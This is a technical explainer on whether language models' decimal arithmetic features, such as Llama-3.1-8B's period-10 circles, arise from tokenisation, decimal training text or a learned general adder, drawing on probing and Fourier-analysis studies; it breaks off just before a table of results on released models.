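# Base-10 arithmetic in language models and whether tokenisation causes it

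## Numbers, tokens and the question to be settled

A language model is a neural network that learns from large amounts of text to predict how a text continues. It receives numbers, like words, as strings of characters, and in ordinary text those strings almost always use the ten decimal digits. Models that learn from such text also treat quantities in a decimal way internally, sometimes when the question doesn't call for it. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found an example in Llama-3.1-8B, a model with about eight billion parameters and weights published by Meta. When asked for the month six months after August, the model adds 6 to 8, the number of the month, to get 14, and then converts 14 into February.

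When asked in words, with no digits, which month is six months after August, Llama-3.1-8B adds using internal features that repeat every 2, 5 or 10, as one would expect of decimal arithmetic. This is roundabout because months repeat every twelve. The model even represents the months internally in a circle, and six steps around it from August would lead directly to February.

There are three possible explanations for why language models use base 10 in arithmetic. It may come from the tokeniser, the fixed procedure that splits text into units before the model processes it, which has its own rules for numbers. It may come from the text itself, where numbers are written in decimal however they are tokenised. Or the model may have learned a working method of addition in training and may reuse it wherever something needs adding. These explanations overlap more than they compete, which is much of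 the reason the question is hard to settle.

### From characters to predictions

A tokeniser splits text into tokens, which can be words, parts of words, single digits or groups of digits. Each tokeniser has a fixed list of permitted tokens, called its vocabulary, and every entry has an ID number. As Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues explain in *TokSuite* (2025), the model uses the ID to look up a row in a table, and that row, a long list of numbers, is the token's embedding. Neither the ID nor the table's structure encodes the fact that the token 7 means one more than the token 6, so the model has to learn anything it represents about either token during training.

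After the lookup comes a stack of layers. At every position in the text the model keeps a running vector, the residual stream, which starts out as the embedding; each layer reads this vector and adds something to it. One half of a layer, attention, moves information between positions (from "August" to the end of the question, say). The other half, the multilayer perceptron or MLP, works on each position separately and consists of thousands of neurons. In Llama-3.1-8B an MLP neuron has two vectors for reading, *g* and *u*, and one for writing, *d*. If the residual stream is *h*, the neuron adds

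$$\mathrm{SiLU}(g\cdot h)\,(u\cdot h)\,d$$

to it, where SiLU is a smooth function that stays near zero for strongly negative inputs and close to the input itself for large positive ones. The multiplication in the middle is worth noticing, because it allows a single neuron to combine two quantities, such as the two numbers in a sum.

The model uses the vector at the last position to compute a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Training compares those probabilities with the token that actually came next and adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss, which is −log *p* if the model gave that token probability *p*. Each run through the layers (a forward pass) yields one token. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026) point out in *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision* that the tokeniser therefore affects what a model has to produce during training as well as what it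 reads. Given 347 + 231 =, a model with a single token for 578 must produce the whole answer in one pass, while a model that writes 5, 7 and 8 as separate tokens has three passes and needs to produce only the 5 in the first.

### How models split 44505

Digit-by-digit tokenisation splits 44505 into 4, 4, 5, 0 and 5, and a vocabulary of ten tokens is enough to write any whole number. Three-digit chunking from the left splits it into 445 and 05. This requires a token for every string of one, two or three digits, or 10 + 100 + 1,000 = 1,110 tokens, and 05 is a different token from 5.

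Chunking can also start from the right. *How Numerical Precision Affects Arithmetical Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs* (2024), a theoretical paper, splits 44505 into 44 and 505, as a comma would. Chunking from the left gives 445 and 05, where the token 445 stands for 44,500, but if the number had one more digit at the end, the same token would stand for 445,000. With chunks from the right, the next-to-last one always counts thousands. The direction of chunking affects how often models add correctly.

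Current models use all of these schemes. Alibaba's Qwen3 takes numbers mostly one digit at a time, according to *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026). Baeumel and colleagues, who looked through the published vocabularies of open models, found only single-digit tokens in Mistral's models and in Google's Gemma series up to Gemma 3. The difference shows up in simple token counts: *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026) lists 99 as two tokens and 100 as three in Gemma and Qwen, but each as one token in Llama 3. (Mistral needs three and four, because its tokeniser puts an extra token for a leading space in front.)

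Llama 3 splits numbers into chunks of up to three digits. Its tokeniser has one token for each integer from 0 to 999, according to *Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), and it splits longer numbers from the left, so that 21645 becomes 216|45 in an example from the blog post *Integer tokenization is now much less insane* (2024). OpenAI's GPT-4o also groups from the left, according to *TokEval* (2026), an evaluation suite for tokenisers. *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (Dutulescu, Ruseti and Dascalu, 2026) reports tokens for all one-, two- and three-digit numbers in OpenAI's open-weight models. Olmo 3 also mainly uses three-digit groups, and the technical report *Motif 3* (2026) gives a rule that splits digits into runs of one to three. Chunking from the right is rarer among open models. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026)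 describes a tokeniser that splits 1234567 into 1|234|567, which the developers chose so that every chunk keeps a fixed place value.

Anthropic does not publish the tokeniser of its Claude models, so outsiders have had to infer how it works. Buckley (2024) told Claude 3 to copy "1000" and cut the reply off after two tokens. The reply was "1", because one of the two tokens was an unexplained extra token that precedes numbers. A tokeniser that groups digits in threes from the left would have produced "100", so Claude 3 appears to group them from the right. The evidence is thinner for the Claude models of September 2026. Desyatirikov (2026), in *Watermark Claims Under Test*, inferred three-digit groups from the token counts that Anthropic's interface returns, but the direction cannot be inferred from counts, because forty digits make fourteen groups from either end.

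Models in the same family can split numbers differently. Llama 1 and 2 used single digits before Llama 3 switched, and Phi-3 and Phi-4 differ in the same way. The splitting rule alone doesn't determine which number tokens a model has, because it only sets an upper limit on the size of a group. *TokEval* describes tokenisers whose rule allowed groups of three digits, but after training, the only number tokens in their vocabularies were the ten single digits.

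Papers often don't say how their models' tokenisers split numbers. Baeumel and colleagues checked 120 papers on numerical reasoning from 2024 and 2025, and eleven mentioned it. Eighty-three compared models that split numbers differently without saying so. A gap that looks like a difference in numerical skill may therefore partly be a difference in what each model had to produce per pass.

Older models split numbers much less regularly than the current models above. GPT-2 and GPT-3 used byte-pair encoding with no special treatment of numbers. The algorithm starts from single characters, merges the most frequent neighbouring pair into a new token, and repeats until the vocabulary is full, so numbers that were common in the training text got their own tokens. *Tokenization counts* (Singh and Strouse, 2024) gives the example that 710 may have a token while 711 has none. Buckley notes that recent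 years, roughly 1930 to 2020, got their own tokens, as did 10000. Numbers without their own token were split unpredictably: 2249 became 2|249, 2250 became 22|50 and 2251 became 225|1. *Integer tokenization is insane* (2023) objected that this was not a decimal format or any other coherent one, which seems fair. OpenAI dropped this scheme with GPT-3.5.

Even regular tokenisation schemes are not neutral between bases. Single digits and three-digit chunks are both decimal units, of size 10 and 10³, so switching between them changes how many digits a token holds, but the model's input is still in base ten.

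### Numbers as positions on circles

The expression *n* mod *T* means the remainder when *n* is divided by *T*, so 17 mod 5 is 2. A period-*T* feature is a part of the model's internal state that repeats each time a number grows by *T*. The usual picture is a circle with room for *T* numbers, on which *n* sits at the angle 360° × *n*/*T*; after *T* steps the count is back where it began. The interpretability company Goodfire, in Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, uses 17 as its example:

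| Period *T* | 17 mod *T* | Angle of 17 | Angle between neighbouring numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 180° | 180° |
| 5 | 2 | 144° | 72° |
| 10 | 7 | 252° | 36° |
| 100 | 17 | 61.2° | 3.6° |

The numbers 17 and 27 occupy the same point on the circles of period 2, 5 and 10, and only the period-100 circle tells them apart. But on that circle 16, 17 and 18 lie within about seven degrees of each other, so a little imprecision would blur them. On the period-2 circle, 17 is directly opposite both 16 and 18. Goodfire thinks this is probably why a model also uses the smaller circles, but calls it something of an open question.

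Such features are decimal because of their periods. A period-10 feature tracks the last digit of a number, and a period-100 feature tracks the last two. Features with periods 2 and 5 can also be computed from the last digit, because 2 and 5 divide ten. In base twelve, the last digit would be enough for periods 2, 3, 4, 6 and 12 instead. Periods 5 and 10 are therefore better evidence that a model uses base ten than period 2, which tracks only whether a number is odd or even and would fit either base.

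### Reading the internal state and changing it

A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read some property, such as *n* mod 10, from a model's internal state. If the probe succeeds, the information is there in an easily readable form. The model may not use that information, however, and a probe can fail even when the information is present. Baeumel and colleagues state explicitly that probes measure only what one can decode.

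To find out about use, researchers interfere with the model while it runs:

- Patching copies part of the internal state from one prompt into another. If the answer changes in the way the copied content predicts, that part of the state was carrying the content.
- Ablation switches off chosen parts, for instance by setting the output of some neurons to zero, to see which abilities suffer.
- Steering pushes the internal state along chosen directions, such as those of a period-10 circle, to see whether the answer moves to match.

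These tools rely on a distinction between a representation and a computation that uses it. A representation is a pattern from which one can read a quantity, and a computation uses such patterns to produce a new quantity on which the answer depends. Feucht and colleagues open their paper by asking whether structure in a model's representations implies structure in its computations. Their own example suggests that it need not, since Llama-3.1-8B represents the months in a clear circle but does not use that circle to add.

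### Three meanings of "artefact"

Someone who learns that a language model adds months in base ten may well dismiss this as an artefact of tokenisation. Researchers use that phrase to mean at least three different things.

"Artifact" can mean a pattern that the model does not use. Goodfire uses this meaning when it denies that its circles are "artifacts of visualization or dimensionality reduction", that is, shapes that the researchers' plotting methods produced or brought out and that play no part in the model's answer. Patching, ablation and steering can test for this. If changing the pattern changes the answer in the predicted way, the pattern is not an artifact in this sense.

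"Artifact" can also mean a pattern inherited from decimal text. Feucht and colleagues, summing up earlier work, describe the geometry of concepts inside models as "an artifact of data statistics". Fu and colleagues' results support some inheritance of this kind for numbers. They counted how often each number occurs in a training corpus and found peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 in the counts, with no model involved. Steering can't rule out this meaning, since a model may use a pattern it inherited. Changing the text itself, for example by writing numbers in another base, would provide relevant evidence.

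"Artefact" can also mean a pattern caused by the tokeniser, one that would weaken or vanish if the same text were split differently. Singh and Strouse use the word in nearly this sense when they call GPT-3's missing number tokens an artefact of how byte-pair encoding builds a vocabulary, but they are describing gaps in a list of tokens. Testing whether the tokeniser also causes patterns in a model's arithmetic requires models that differ only in their tokeniser. The tokeniser and the text are also not fully separate, because byte-pair encoding builds its vocabulary from text.

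Only the first of these meanings conflicts with the idea that the model has learned something that works. Children learn to add in columns of ones, tens and hundreds because their numerals are decimal, and the method still gives the right sum. A tokeniser can have the same kind of influence. Fu and colleagues trained models from scratch on addition alone and found that the tokeniser determined whether periodic structure reliably formed. When an answer ran over several tokens of up to three digits each, the model had to work out sums modulo 1,000, and it developed circular representations as a result. The tokeniser caused these representations, and they are part of a procedure for adding correctly. Similarly, proof that Llama-3.1-8B uses its period-10 features when it adds six months to August does not show whether another tokeniser, or training text in base twelve, would have given it different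 features.

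## What a tokeniser should cause, in theory

Grouping the digits of a number amounts to changing its base. *How Numerical Precision Affects Arithmetical Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs* states this as a general result: if a tokeniser groups the digits of a base-*p* number *c* at a time, starting from the right, the tokens are the digits of the same number in base $p^c$. A group of digits $a_{c-1}\dots a_1a_0$ becomes the single digit

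$$a_{c-1}p^{c-1}+\dots+a_1p+a_0,$$

which lies between 0 and $p^c-1$, as a digit in base $p^c$ should. For decimal text in groups of three, the base is 10³ = 1,000. The paper's example is 44505 + 9416 = 53921. In chunks this reads 44|505 + 9|416 = 53|921, a sum of two-digit numbers in base 1,000.

*Scaling Behavior for Large Language Models regarding Numeral Systems* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2024) also treats one-digit and three-digit tokens as base 10 and base 1,000, but calls the match rough. The base-1,000 digit five, for example, is written 5 at the front of a number and 005 anywhere else.

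### One sum, chunk by chunk

Adding 347508 and 221716 takes six columns with digit tokens, as children do it at school, but only two with three-digit chunks. The right column gives 508 + 716 = 1224, which leaves 224 and carries 1. The left column gives 347 + 221 + 1 = 569, so the answer is 569224.

If *i* counts the chunks from the right, starting at 0, then each chunk of the answer follows the rule that Fu and colleagues give:

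$$c_i=(a_i+b_i+\gamma_i)\bmod 1000$$

Here $a_i$ and $b_i$ are the chunks being added and $\gamma_i$ is the carry coming in, which is 0 or 1 (always 0 for the rightmost chunk). The carry going out is 1 if the sum in brackets reaches 1,000. The same rule applies to digit tokens, with 10 in place of 1,000.

Chunking gives a model fewer columns, but each column is much harder. There are 100 possible pairs of digits and a million possible pairs of three-digit chunks, before counting carries. Each token also appears less often in training. If digits were evenly spread, a given one-digit token would appear 300 times as often as a given three-digit token in the same text. Zhou and colleagues put the real gap at tenfold or more, and think this is why one-digit tokens need less training data.

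### Why periods that divide 1,000 are useful

In the right-hand column, the model has to get from 1224 to 224. A feature that is the same for both numbers would help.

On a circle of period 10, 508 is at position 8 and 716 is at position 6. Adding them gives 14 steps, which ends at position 4, the same position as 224. Dropping the 1,000 doesn't change the position because 1,000 steps are exactly 100 full turns. On a circle of period 7, 508 is at position 4 and 716 is at position 2, so the sum ends at position 6, but 224 is at position 0. Here 1,000 steps are 142 full turns plus six steps, and the model would have to correct for those six steps every time a column overflowed.

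Periods that divide 1,000 need no such correction. Since 1,000 = 2³ × 5³, it has fifteen divisors greater than 1: 2, 4, 5, 8, 10, 20, 25, 40, 50, 100, 125, 200, 250, 500 and 1,000.

Fu and colleagues extend the argument. Their models use the same table of embeddings to read tokens and to score possible answers, so training them to get remainders right acts directly on the embeddings. They infer that this produces a strong period-1,000 pattern, and with it patterns at all the divisors of 1,000. The claim about the divisors does not seem to follow. Their measure of strength at period 1,000 adds up every wave that fits a whole number of times into 1,000 numbers, which covers every possible wave in a table of 1,000 embeddings. The total could be large even if periods 2, 5 and 10 contributed almost nothing. The overflow argument shows that these periods are convenient, but not that training has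 to find them.

### Splitting ten into two and five

The Chinese Remainder Theorem gives a separate reason to expect small periods. If *n* is a product of coprime factors (factors that share no divisor above 1), one can add modulo *n* by adding modulo each factor separately, and the remainders together determine the answer. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) state this in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*.

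Ten is 2 × 5, so the theorem applies to last digits. In 508 + 716, the last digits are 8 and 6. Their remainders modulo 2 are both 0, which add to 0, and their remainders modulo 5 are 3 and 1, which add to 4. The only digit with remainder 0 modulo 2 and remainder 4 modulo 5 is 4. The last digit of the sum can therefore be found from two independent calculations, one with two possible results and one with five.

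Fifteen is 3 × 5, so Fu and colleagues expect a model that adds in base 15 to favour periods 3, 5 and 15. They expect no preferred periods in base 16, because 16 is 2⁴ and can't be split into coprime factors. Splitting it into 2 and 8 adds no information, since the remainder modulo 8 already shows whether a number is even. They trained models in all three bases to test these predictions.

The theorem implies that remainders modulo 8 and 125, the coprime factors of 1,000, determine a three-digit chunk. For example, 224 is the only whole number below 1,000 that leaves remainder 0 modulo 8 and 99 modulo 125. Remainders modulo 2 and 5 determine only the chunk's last digit.

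Nor does the theorem oblige a network to use any split at all. McCracken and colleagues expected it to. They trained small networks on addition modulo *n* and did find, for *n* = 66, that the networks preferred frequencies matching the divisors. (The frequency *f* is the number of turns around the circle as a number runs from 0 to *n*.) But a network often learned just one such frequency and several others that matched no divisor, and the two kinds of neuron behaved in much the same way. Their explanation is that a network can score each candidate answer *k* to *a* + *b* by adding up waves:

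$$\text{score}(k)=\sum_{f}\cos\frac{2\pi f\,(k-a-b)}{n}$$

Every cosine equals 1 at the right answer, while at wrong answers the cosines differ and partly cancel. Randomly chosen frequencies usually work, and the number needed grows only with log *n*. So a circle that turns seven times in 1,000 numbers would also work for three-digit chunks, although it isn't decimal.

### Sums that fit in one token

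All of this depends on numbers overflowing, which doesn't happen in 347 + 231 = 578 when each number has one token. Fu and colleagues point out that if every answer is below 1,000, the training examples are the same for addition modulo 1,000 as for addition modulo 1,111. There are 500,500 such sums, and a model might memorise them, use the sizes of the numbers, or use circles of some arbitrary period. Training would not favour any of these methods for how it handles remainders.

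This applies to the August question, because 6 + 8 = 14 is a sum of this kind in Llama 3's tokens. Sums like it would not by themselves have taught the model to use periods 2, 5 and 10. With digit tokens they might have, because 14 would then be two tokens, and the second, 4, is 14 mod 10.

### What the loss rewards

A tokeniser also changes how training corrects mistakes, because the loss applies to one output token at a time. Baeumel and colleagues compare the chances of a random guess when the answer is 578. A model guessing among the valid tokens gets a digit token right 1 time in 10 and a three-digit token right 1 time in 1,000. The chance of guessing the whole answer is the same either way, since (1/10)³ = 1/1,000. The total loss, −log *p*, is also the same, at about 2.3 for each of three digit tokens or 6.9 for one three-digit token.

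Tokenisation changes the feedback a model gets in training. With digit tokens, 578 has a separate loss for each digit, and the model predicts the 7 with the correct 5 already in its input. If 578 is a single token, there is one loss, which depends only on the probability of 578, so 579 counts as no nearer than 112. However, a model that spreads its probability evenly over the ten tokens from 570 to 579 has a loss of 2.3, the same as a digit-token model that is certain of the first two digits and gives every third digit equal probability. Baeumel and colleagues' conclusion that a multi-digit token earns no partial credit for correct digits is therefore slightly too strong, though the model first has to learn that those ten tokens belong together.

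Baeumel and colleagues derive from this what they call the minimal computation hypothesis, that training pushes a model to work out only what the next token requires. If they are right, how the output is tokenised matters much more than how the question is. Ordinary models use one tokeniser for both, so Baeumel and colleagues had to train small models with separate ones to test this.

Carries complicate the hypothesis because models normally write the leading token first. In 347508 + 221716, the first chunk of the answer is 568 or 569, depending on whether 508 + 716 reaches 1,000. The model must work this out before it writes anything, although the loss at that point covers only the first chunk. Baeumel and colleagues therefore expect a model to work on later chunks in advance when a carry requires it, but they suspect that this work is less reliable because it is rewarded only indirectly.

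### Why period 10 needs a further reason

Three-digit chunking on its own predicts base 1,000. It allows period 10, but also periods 8 and 125, because all three divide 1,000. Feucht and colleagues looked for every period up to 150 in Llama-3.1-8B's sums and could reliably recover only 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. These all divide 1,000, but so do 4, 8, 25 and 125, which were not reliably recovered. Something other than chunk size must therefore determine which divisors appear.

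Levy and Geva (2024) faced the same puzzle in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*. They found separate circles for a number's decimal digits in Llama 3, and called this surprising because tokens for multi-digit numbers are "not naturally base 10". They offer two reasons. The first is that separate digits resist noise. An error of 1% turns 120 into 121 if the model stores a single quantity, but is too small to turn one digit into another. This advantage would apply equally well to base 12. The second is that models often need a number's individual digits to process ordinary text, and only this reason favours base 10.

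Varying the length of the chunks would not settle the matter, because 10, 100 and 1,000 have the same prime factors.

### Chunks that do not line up

The base-1,000 reading also requires digits to be chunked from the right, but many tokenisers chunk them from the left. *Broken Tokens?* (2025) explains that Llama 3.1 does this because its splitting rule scans from the left and takes as many digits as allowed. Chunking from the right is harder because the rule must first find the end of the number. According to the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report*, the developers' first rule for this could take minutes on a single document with very long strings of digits, so they had to replace it.

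The example above doesn't show the problem, because six-digit numbers split into the same two chunks from either end. Singh and Strouse give a sum that does, 8302080 + 3529456 = 11831536. Split from the left, the addends are 830|208|0 and 352|945|6. Adding column by column gives 6, then 153 with a carry, then 1183, or 1183|153|6. But the tokeniser splits the answer as 118|315|36, and none of these chunks is the result of a column. The model has to regroup digits across the chunk boundaries.

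Chunking from the left weakens the case for base 1,000, but it may also help explain base ten. To regroup digits, a model needs to know the individual digits inside each chunk. The last chunk also often has only one or two digits, so the rule for that column becomes addition modulo 10 or 100. The only periods above 1 that divide 10, 100 and 1,000 are 2, 5 and 10. Chunking from the left might therefore favour decimal features because it fits base 1,000 badly. Even if such features would be useful, training may not produce them.

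### What each explanation predicts

The table below treats each explanation separately, though they could act together. For example, a tokeniser could help to form an adder that the model later uses for everything. Changing the base does little to separate the tokeniser's effect from the text's, because rewriting the numbers changes both. The general-adder explanation predicts that a model uses the same periods for every kind of sum, but not which periods it learns.

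| What changes | Tokeniser | Decimal text | Learned general adder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit tokens replace three-digit chunks | Periods 2, 5 and 10 with digits; any divisor of 1,000 with chunks | Periods 2, 5 and 10 with both | Periods may differ between models, but each model uses one set for all sums |
| Every number and answer fits in one token | Periodic features become unreliable | Periods 2, 5 and 10 remain | The model reuses whatever method it has learned |
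| Chunks start from the left, not the right | Addition by whole chunks breaks down where chunks do not line up | No change in periods | The same adder, with more errors where chunks do not line up |
| Numbers appear in another base | Periods follow the factors of the new base: 3, 5 and 15 in base 15, none preferred in base 16 | Periods follow patterns in how often the text uses each number in the new base | New periods, again shared by all sums |
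| The question uses words, as in "six months after August" | Decimal features weaken, as there are no number tokens to split | Features follow the use of the words, so period 12 for months | The same decimal features and neurons as for 6 + 8 |

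## Periodic patterns in number embeddings and the text that produces them

Researchers can look for periodic features in a model's number embeddings without running the model. Zhou, Fu and colleagues did this for GPT-2-XL, an OpenAI model from 2019 with a token for each number up to 520, in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (2024). They found strong patterns with periods 2, 2.5, 5 and 10. Fu and colleagues have since found peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 in every pretrained system they examined. These include transformers (models with the attention layers described earlier) from GPT-2 to Llama 4, and recurrent models such as Mamba, which process text one token at a time and carry a running summary. They also include GloVe and FastText, older methods that give each word a fixed embedding.

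The raw counts of how often each number occurs in text also have these peaks. A list of counts can't do addition, so the peaks alone are not evidence that a model has learned arithmetic.

### What a spike measures

Let $e(n)$ be the embedding of the number *n*, and *N* the number of embeddings. The Fourier transform at frequency *ν*, which corresponds to a period of 1/*ν*, is

$$F_\nu=\frac{1}{\sqrt N}\sum_{n=0}^{N-1}e(n)\,\exp(-2\pi i\nu n)$$

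The exponential goes once around a circle every 1/*ν* numbers. If the embeddings vary with the same period, the terms of the sum reinforce each other; otherwise they mostly cancel. The Fourier power $\|F_\nu\|^2$ is the squared length of the resulting vector across all embedding coordinates. A Fourier spike at period *T* is a peak in power at frequency 1/*T* compared with nearby frequencies.

A pattern that repeats every ten numbers usually has power at every multiple of 1/10, much as a musical note has overtones. Fu and colleagues add these up:

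$$\Phi_T=\sum_{\ell=1}^{T-1}\|F_{\ell/T}\|^2$$

For *T* = 10, this covers the frequencies 1/10, 2/10, ..., 9/10. Those above 1/2 mirror those below, which leaves periods of 10, 5, 3⅓, 2.5 and 2. The period of 2.5 in GPT-2-XL is therefore a harmonic of period 10.

Because of overtones, a spike at period 2 can also appear without a preference for even numbers. If people's only preference were for writing multiples of ten, the counts would have equally tall peaks at all five periods. Adding a weaker preference for numbers ending in 5 would raise the peaks at 5 and 2.5 and lower the other three.

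People write numbers roughly like this. Woodin, Winter and colleagues (2023), in *Large-scale patterns of number use in spoken and written English*, analysed 1.7 million numbers in the British National Corpus and found that round numbers are more frequent than other numbers of similar size. One likely reason is that people round numbers, for example by saying that 100 people came to a lecture when 99 did. Jansen and Pollmann (2001), in *On Round Numbers*, found that roundness also affects how often numbers occur in Dutch, German and French.

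Fu and colleagues counted tokens, so the tokeniser has some influence on their counts. Llama 3's tokeniser, for example, splits 1995 into 199 and 5. But the tokeniser is unlikely to be the source of the peaks, because Woodin and colleagues counted whole numbers, and GloVe has embeddings for whole words, not for chunks of digits.

### From spikes to readable remainders

To find out whether the embeddings contain usable remainders, Fu and colleagues trained linear probes to predict *n* mod *T* and tested them on numbers left out of the probe's training. They scored the probes with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for guessing:

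$$\kappa=\frac{\text{accuracy}-1/T}{1-1/T}$$

Kappa, expressed here as a percentage, is 0 at chance and 100 for a perfect probe. For the last digit (*T* = 10), guessing is right 10% of the time, so a kappa of 85.4 means an accuracy of about 87%.

Their first theorem explains how spikes relate to these scores. Sort the numbers into *T* groups by their remainder, and let $\mu_r$ be the average embedding of group *r* and $\mu$ the average of all the embeddings. If *T* divides *N*, then

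$$\frac1T\sum_{r=0}^{T-1}\|\mu_r-\mu\|^2=\frac{\Phi_T}{N}$$

$\Phi_{10}$ measures how far apart the average embeddings for the ten last digits are, not how widely individual numbers scatter around those averages. The theorem shows that no linear probe can beat chance if $\Phi_T$ is zero, but that $\Phi_T$ can be arbitrarily large while the best linear probe barely beats chance. Fu and colleagues therefore call a spike necessary but not sufficient.

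The first part is slightly too strong. Suppose that 0, 2 and 4 have the one-dimensional embeddings −2, 1 and 1, while 1, 3 and 5 all have the embedding 0. The even and odd numbers' embeddings both average 0, so $\Phi_2$ is zero, but a probe that labels everything above 0.5 as even is right for five of the six numbers. A perfect linear probe does need some power at the right frequencies, because groups that it separates completely can't have the same average, but that power needn't form a visible spike.

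Fu and colleagues prove the second part with an embedding that is a single number:

$$e(n)=A\,(n\bmod T)+B\,\lfloor n/T\rfloor$$

Here ⌊*n*/*T*⌋ is *n*/*T* rounded down. With *T* = 10, *A* multiplies the last digit and *B* multiplies the rest of the number, so 473 has the embedding 3*A* + 47*B*. Fu and colleagues' example has *A* = 5 and a thousand numbers, with *B* either 0.03 or 31:

| *n* | *e*(*n*) with *B* = 0.03 | *e*(*n*) with *B* = 31 |
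|---|---|---|
| 473 | 16.41 | 1,472 |
| 474 | 21.41 | 1,477 |
| 479 | 46.41 | 1,502 |
| 483 | 16.44 | 1,503 |
| 983 | 17.94 | 3,053 |

With the small *B*, all numbers ending in 3 lie between 15 and 17.97, and all those ending in 4 lie between 20 and 22.97, so a linear probe can divide the line into ten stretches, one for each digit, without error. With the large *B*, numbers ending in 3 are spread along the entire line. A linear probe can still divide the line into at most ten stretches with one label each, and any long stretch contains all ten last digits about equally often, so the probe's accuracy can't rise much above 11%.

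$\Phi_{10}$ is 206,250 in both cases, because *B* shifts the averages of all ten groups equally, but the peak stands out far less when *B* is large. The power at period 10 is $(10A/B)^2$ times the level expected from neighbouring frequencies, which is about 2.8 million times with the small *B* but only 2.6 times with the large one. At *B* = 50 the embedding is 5*n*, which has no peak at period 10, although $\Phi_{10}$ is still 206,250. The construction therefore proves that power is not enough, but it is a rather weak example of a tall peak that no probe can use.

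A tall spike can be useless because period 10 accounts for so few of the frequencies. A thousand embeddings have a thousand frequencies, of which one is the overall average, nine belong to period 10, and 990 belong to variation within the groups. If each of the nine had twenty times the power of each of the 990, the spikes would be obvious on a graph, but the last digit would account for only 180/(180 + 990), or about 15%, of the variation between embeddings.

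Real embeddings have many dimensions, so a probe can look for a direction in which the groups overlap less. Fu and colleagues measure the best separation available along any direction *v* by

$$\lambda=\max_v\frac{v^\top S_B\,v}{v^\top S_W\,v}$$

where $S_B$ describes the spread of the group averages and $S_W$ the spread within groups. They compared a transformer with an LSTM, a type of recurrent network from 1997, after training both on the same text. The LSTM had the larger $\Phi_{10}$, but its λ was about a hundred times smaller, and its probes stayed at chance for every remainder. Its embeddings varied thousands of times more in some directions than in others within each group, and the periodic signal was lost in that variation.

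The LSTM's spectrum also closely resembled that of the raw counts, so its embeddings may contain little information about numbers beyond how common they are. An LSTM with four layers did no better than the one with twelve. But when Fu and colleagues added residual connections, which let each layer add to a running vector as in a transformer, kappa rose to 85 for odd and even numbers and to 39 for last digits. The text had not changed, so the failure was due to the network's design.

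### Removing information from the text

To find out which parts of the text make last digits readable, Fu and colleagues trained transformers with about 300 million parameters on ten billion tokens of web text. They used Llama 3's tokeniser throughout and removed different information each time:

- They replaced every number token with a random one, drawn according to how common each number token is in the whole corpus.
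- They swapped in runs of numbers from other documents, which kept the order of the numbers but broke their connection with the surrounding words.
- They left the text alone but blocked attention between segments, so that at most one, two or eight number tokens could interact.
- They cut the text into windows of 2, 4, 8 or 64 tokens.

| Training text | Kappa for *n* mod 10 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
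| Unchanged | 85.4 | 87% |
| At most eight numbers interact | 77.2 | 79% |
| Windows of 64 tokens | 72.0 | 75% |
| At most two numbers interact | 53.0 | 58% |
| Windows of 8 tokens | 51.7 | 57% |
| Windows of 4 tokens | 47.4 | 53% |
| No numbers interact | 45.0 | 51% |
| Windows of 2 tokens | 40.6 | 47% |
| Numbers swapped between documents | 28.8 | 36% |
| Numbers redrawn by frequency | about 0 | about 10% |

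The Fourier spikes were nearly identical in all of these models, including the one trained on randomly redrawn numbers, so how often each number occurs is enough to produce them. Making the last digits readable also requires information about which words and numbers occur together.

The model in which no numbers could interact is the most informative about tokenisation. Each segment had at most one number token, so it couldn't contain a sum written in digits, or even both parts of a number such as 216|45. The earlier argument about chunks that overflow at 1,000 can't apply, because the model never had two chunks to combine. Kappa still reached 45.0 for last digits and 85.9 for whether a number was odd or even. Text can therefore produce readable decimal structure without any arithmetic on digits.

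However, the other numbers matter less than the drop from 85.4 to 45.0 suggests, because the segments ended midway between one number and the next, so the model also lost many of the surrounding words. With 64-token windows, which kept nearby numbers but removed distant context, the drop was about 13 points.

Fu and colleagues do not say which words carry the information. The word "about" probably precedes 50 more often than 47, so it could help a model identify round numbers, but roundness wouldn't help it tell numbers ending in 3 from those ending in 7.

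The scores for other remainders show how much a linear probe depends on the layout of the embeddings. On unchanged text, kappa was 96.1 for *n* mod 2, 85.4 for *n* mod 10 and only 63.5 for *n* mod 5. The last digit determines *n* mod 5, so the probe for *n* mod 10, which was right 87% of the time, could be used to work out *n* mod 5 at least as accurately. The direct probe for *n* mod 5 was right only 71% of the time. It has to group numbers ending in 3 with those ending in 8, for example, which lie opposite each other on a circle of period 10. Kappa was 34.9 for *n* mod 4, and near chance for remainders modulo 3, 7 and 9.

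Fu and colleagues also trained two of the models further on sums of six-digit and nine-digit numbers. The model first trained on unchanged text learned addition faster than the one first trained on text with randomly redrawn numbers. This fits the idea that readable remainders help with addition, but it is weak evidence, because redrawing the numbers also removed almost everything else a model could learn about them from text.

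### The network and the optimiser

Keeping both the text and the tokeniser fixed, Fu and colleagues varied the type of network and the optimiser, the rule that turns the loss into changes to the parameters. Gated DeltaNet and Mamba-2 are recent recurrent models. The scores are for last digits:

| Network | Kappa with Muon | Kappa with AdamW |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 85.4 | 72.1 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 77.8 | 69.7 |
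| Mamba-2 | 76.7 | 80.1 |
| LSTM | – | near 0 |

All of these networks had spikes at the same periods, so knowing the text and the tokeniser would not be enough to predict which networks had readable remainders. Neither optimiser was better in every case.

Simpler methods also extracted some decimal structure from the same text. Word2vec, an older method that learns a word's embedding from its neighbours, scored 29.3. A table of how much more often two words occur together than by chance scored 27.1. The transformer in which no numbers could interact scored 45.0, so it extracted more of this structure from the words around a number than either method did.

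These comparisons all used the same tokeniser, so they don't measure its effect. Fu and colleagues, however, varied the tokeniser in their models trained only on addition.

### Remainders in released models

Fu and colleagues ran the same probes on eight published models, using all the numbers below 1,000 that have their own token. The table gives kappa, starting with remainders modulo divisors of 1,000:

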